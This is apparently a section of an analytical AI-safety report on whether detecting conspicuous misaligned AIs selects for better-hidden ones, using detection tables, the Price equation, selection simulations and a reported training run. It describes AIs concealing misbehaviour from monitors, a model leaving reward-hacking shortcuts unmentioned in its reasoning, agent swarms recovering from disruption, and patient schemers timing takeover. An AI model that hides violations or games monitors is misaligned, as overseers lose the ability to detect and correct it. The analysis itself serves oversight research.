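Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that more AI projects would make it harder for people to find and disable dangerous systems, or to agree not to build them at all, so they don't conclude that the world should build more AIs. They are more confident about measures such as software that automatically finds and repairs security flaws. Such software would help AIs defend themselves against one another and make it harder for any misaligned AI, with or without rivals, to take over.

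## Whether catching some AIs leaves better-hidden ones

Another part of the argument from accumulating risk is that people catch the most detectable AIs first, so the remaining ones are harder to find. The Cooperative AI Foundation made a similar argument in August 2026 about swarms, or groups of cooperating agents. It expects the surviving swarms to be more covert and persistent, and therefore more ambitious, whether people shut swarms down on purpose or disrupt them by accident.

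Its example is the message board that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack rebuilt after OpenAI unknowingly erased it. This shows that agents can recover from a disruption. But nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, so the example is weak evidence that one kind of agent outlasts another, and the argument is supported mostly by arithmetic.

### Sorting a fixed group

Suppose there are 100 misaligned AIs, and no new ones appear. Fifty are conspicuous, and people have a 50 percent chance of catching each of them in any period. The other fifty are elusive, and people have a 5 percent chance of catching each of those. The table gives the expected numbers at the start of each period.

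| Period | Conspicuous AIs | Elusive AIs | Elusive share | Average chance of detection | Catches during the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 27.5% | 27.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 47.5 | 66% | 20.5% | 14.9 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 45.1 | 78% | 14.8% | 8.5 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 42.9 | 87% | 10.7% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 40.7 | 93% | 8.2% | 3.6 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 38.7 | 96% | 6.7% | 2.7 |

After five periods, about 40 AIs remain, and 96 percent of them are elusive. The average chance of detection has fallen from 27.5 percent to under 7 percent. But the number of elusive AIs has also fallen, from 50 to about 39, and none of them has become better at hiding. Catching the easier targets has not in itself created any new danger. If people had caught none of the AIs, they would still face all 50 elusive ones, as well as 50 conspicuous ones.

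A trait can become more common through selection, when its carriers survive or reproduce better than others, or through a change in transmission, when successors differ from their predecessors. Biologists separate the two effects with the Price equation, which *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) applies to AIs that copy themselves. When successors are identical to their predecessors, a trait's share rises by the covariance between having the trait and surviving, divided by the average survival rate. In the first period of the example, the covariance is 0.1125 and the average survival rate is 0.725, so selection alone raises the elusive share by 15.5 percentage points, from 50 to 65.5 percent. People can end up worse off than they started only if new AIs arrive or the existing ones change.

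### When new AIs replace the ones people catch

Cadotte compares the problem to drug resistance. An antibiotic can kill the susceptible bacteria while resistant strains survive and cause later infections, and chemotherapy can shrink a tumour while drug-tolerant cells survive and cause a relapse. These survivors multiply, whereas a misaligned model in a company's data centre may never copy itself. But a developer that catches such a model will probably build a replacement. The next table shows how much the replacements matter if the total number of AIs stays at 100.

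| Replacement for each AI that people catch | Elusive misaligned AIs after five periods |
|---|---|
| A trustworthy AI | 39 |
| A misaligned AI, equally likely to be conspicuous or elusive | 83 |
| A misaligned AI of the same type as a randomly chosen survivor | 96 |

Most of the increase comes from the steady supply of new misaligned AIs rather than from inheritance. The conspicuous newcomers are soon caught, while the elusive ones accumulate. If half of the misaligned replacements are elusive, the number of elusive AIs grows in the first period as long as more than about 18 percent of all replacements are misaligned.

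Cadotte proves a more general version of this. If a fraction *b* of a group remains from one period to the next and *F* new members arrive each period, the group settles at *F*/(1 − *b*) members, even though it would die out without new arrivals. In the example, *b* is 0.95 for an elusive AI, so each arrival adds 20 periods of exposure to a hidden AI, compared with two for a conspicuous one. Halving the number of elusive arrivals would reduce their eventual number as much as doubling the chance of catching each one. Developers who learn from a catch how to avoid building the next misaligned AI therefore gain at least as much as those who only learn how to detect it.

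Concealment could also pass from one model to the next, because developers often start from an earlier model, reuse its training data or copy a method that produced good test results. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this using simulated models that each hold a set of beliefs. Each belief has a score on an alignment test and a separate true value to the world. A deceptive belief scores well but does harm. Models with better scores contribute more to the next generation.

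When the test scores had no relation to true value, about 35 percent of beliefs ended up deceptive, compared with an expected 25 percent at the start, but none did when the two matched perfectly. Stronger selection on the test made little difference as long as models only inherited existing beliefs, because selection soon ran out of variation. Once new beliefs could enter at random, strong selection raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, which made the models look much better aligned. But their true value got slightly worse as selection became stronger, making them a little more harmful.

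Eicher also tried gradually improving the evaluators, which cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered the models' test scores. A company that competes on those scores would find this unattractive. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' true value when done on its own. Combining both measures in a population that kept producing new beliefs cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points without a significant loss in scores.

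The beliefs in these simulations are pairs of random numbers, so the simulations can show what selection can do but give little evidence of how fast it works on real models. Cadotte adds that evidence of evolution among deployed AIs would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. It is uncertain when, or whether, AIs will evolve this way without human direction.

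AIs may also learn from published incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects accounts of the Hugging Face attack to end up in future training data, and at least some OpenAI models interacted with the swarm during their own training. Filtering the data may not remove the influence completely if some of the data comes from a model that has already encountered the events. The Foundation doesn't expect a large effect from one incident, but thinks repeated incidents could strengthen the tendency to form swarms from one generation of models to the next.

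Even a modest improvement in concealment would matter, because the chance of detection is part of the risk an AI takes by waiting. In the earlier table for a lone schemer, cutting that risk from 5 percent to 2 percent a month doubled the overall chance of takeover, from 27 percent to 54 percent. Developers could limit what AIs learn from incidents by keeping the details of their monitoring private, while still publishing what happened and what they changed in training.

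### Training against visible misbehaviour

Selection also happens within a single model, because training strengthens some behaviours and weakens others. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some whenever an imperfect monitor detects that it broke a safety rule.

Suppose the agent gains 10 points by breaking the rule and loses 100 if the monitor detects it. If the monitor detects one kind of violation half the time, the agent loses 40 points on average for each attempt. If it detects another kind only 5 percent of the time, the agent gains 5 points on average. Training would discourage the first kind and encourage the second. Raising the penalty to 300 points would make the agent lose points on the second kind too, but a violation with a 1 percent chance of detection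 would still gain it 7 on average. Baum concludes that better monitors help but don't remove the underlying problem, and that further training can make the agent better at avoiding them.

The agent need not intend any of this. In a toy training run in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), traits that earned no reward themselves became more common if they correlated with reward and rarer if they correlated negatively with it, closely following the Price equation. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) draws an analogy between models under repeated evaluation and prey animals, which evolve camouflage without choosing to, but leaves open how the process would work in a particular model.

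Google reports an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the model left 36.4 percent of the shortcuts it took unmentioned, up from 11.2 percent.

The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that features typical of shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions. If those features track how many shortcuts the model took, the number it left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the written reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less.

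This is good evidence that training can hide misbehaviour without stopping it, although it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. It is not evidence about rivalry, because Google was training a single model with no competitor and was not removing some AIs and keeping others. A developer that made the same mistake with a lone schemer would also teach it to hide. Google now cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

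Rivalry could still make such mistakes more likely. After a failed attack, developers under public pressure might train every model against the attacker's visible behavior, and the models could respond by doing the same things less visibly. Developers need a way to tell whether training has reduced a bad trait or only its outward signs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could settle some arguments that now depend on intuition, if researchers can detect the trait.

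### Mistaking fewer detections for less danger

In the example with 100 AIs, catches fall by 90 percent, from 27.5 in the first period to 2.7 in the sixth. Over the same time, the number of AIs falls by only 60 percent, and the number of elusive ones by 23 percent. A government that judged the danger by the number of catches would think it had nearly solved the problem.

A statistician could make a subtler version of the same mistake by assuming that all the AIs are equally detectable. The fall from 27.5 catches in the first period to 14.9 in the second would then imply a detection chance of about 46 percent per period and an original group of about 60, leaving about 18 AIs after 42 catches. In fact 58 remain, because most of the AIs caught in the first two periods were conspicuous, and how quickly they were caught reveals little about the others.

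Google's training run shows the same problem on a smaller scale. A monitor that counted open discussion of shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement while shortcuts were probably becoming more common. Detections can also fall because monitoring gets worse. The UK AI Security Institute's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

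Developers could test their monitors by planting deliberately misaligned models. If the monitors caught one in fifteen of these, developers would estimate from 2.7 real catches that about 40 misaligned AIs were present, which is correct for the sixth period. But developers would probably design the planted models to resemble the AIs they had already caught, since they would not have seen the others. The monitors might then catch half of the planted models, and developers would estimate from the same 2.7 catches that only about five real misaligned AIs were present.

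People who believe the danger has passed may reduce monitoring or give AIs more access. Both would help the remaining AIs.

### Whether a lone schemer would be just as well hidden

The argument so far is that rivals become harder to find over time. It counts against rivalry only if they end up harder to find than a lone patient schemer would have been.

A patient schemer hides from the beginning, so in the example it would be one of the elusive AIs. Catching the conspicuous rivals makes the average remaining rival more like the lone schemer, but it doesn't make any rival better hidden than the schemer. It also gives people about sixty examples of misaligned AIs to study and shows them that such AIs exist, which a lone schemer would never do. People who face a lone schemer may have caught nothing, and could easily take this as a sign that nothing is there.

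The same filter would operate with only one misaligned AI at a time, as long as a single developer kept replacing the ones it caught. Suppose each replacement is also misaligned and is equally likely to be conspicuous or elusive. A conspicuous model lasts two periods on average and an elusive one lasts 20, so in the long run the model in use would be elusive about 91 percent of the time.

The best counterargument is that an AI may want to hide but not be good at it. If we draw a lone AI at random from the mixed group, it has a 39 percent chance of being elusive and still undetected after five periods. If we draw four rivals independently, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one of them is. Having more AIs makes it more likely that one stays hidden, just as more takeover attempts make it more likely that one succeeds.

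A larger group of AIs is also likely to include more extreme ones. Suppose each AI's chance of being detected in a given period is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and 50 percent. That chance would average 25 percent for a single AI, 10 percent for the best hidden of four and 2.4 percent for the best hidden of twenty. Variation among AIs therefore produces an unusually well-hidden last survivor as well as an overconfident first attacker. Patience and good concealment may be connected, since an AI that takes fewer risks will probably attack later and be harder to catch. Early failures would then remove the impatient AIs and leave the patient ones.

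Which reply is stronger depends on how we choose the lone AI. If it is already as well hidden as the best of the rivals, the rivals are no harder to detect individually, although people may have more hidden AIs to find. If it is an ordinary misaligned AI that happens to be alone, rivalry makes it much more likely that there will be a very well-hidden AI. When we compare rivals with a patient schemer, we mostly assume the first case, so the selection argument adds little of its own. Someone deciding whether the world should have one AI developer or ten can't assume that case, because nobody knows in advance how well a single developer's AI would hide.

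Rivals might have an advantage even over an equally well-hidden lone schemer, because they can learn from one another's failures. A lone schemer has no failed competitors to study, though it can read about past incidents. But people also learn from the rivals' failures. If the chance of catching an elusive AI stays at 5 percent per period, it has a 60 percent chance of staying hidden for ten periods. That falls to 35 percent if people learn enough to double the chance of catching it, and rises to 78 percent if the AI learns enough to halve it. Nobody has measured which side would learn faster. Investigators can examine a captured model and its records directly, while a hidden AI may know only what they publish. But Cotra expects agents to pay more attention to human observers as they become more capable, which would make them harder to catch whether or not they had seen a rival fail.

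A well-hidden AI also faces pressure to attack early, because another AI could win first. But each rival that people catch relieves some of this pressure on the others, just as a rival's visible failure does. If people catch all but one of the rivals, they will face a lone patient schemer, although they can study the captured AIs to learn how to find it.
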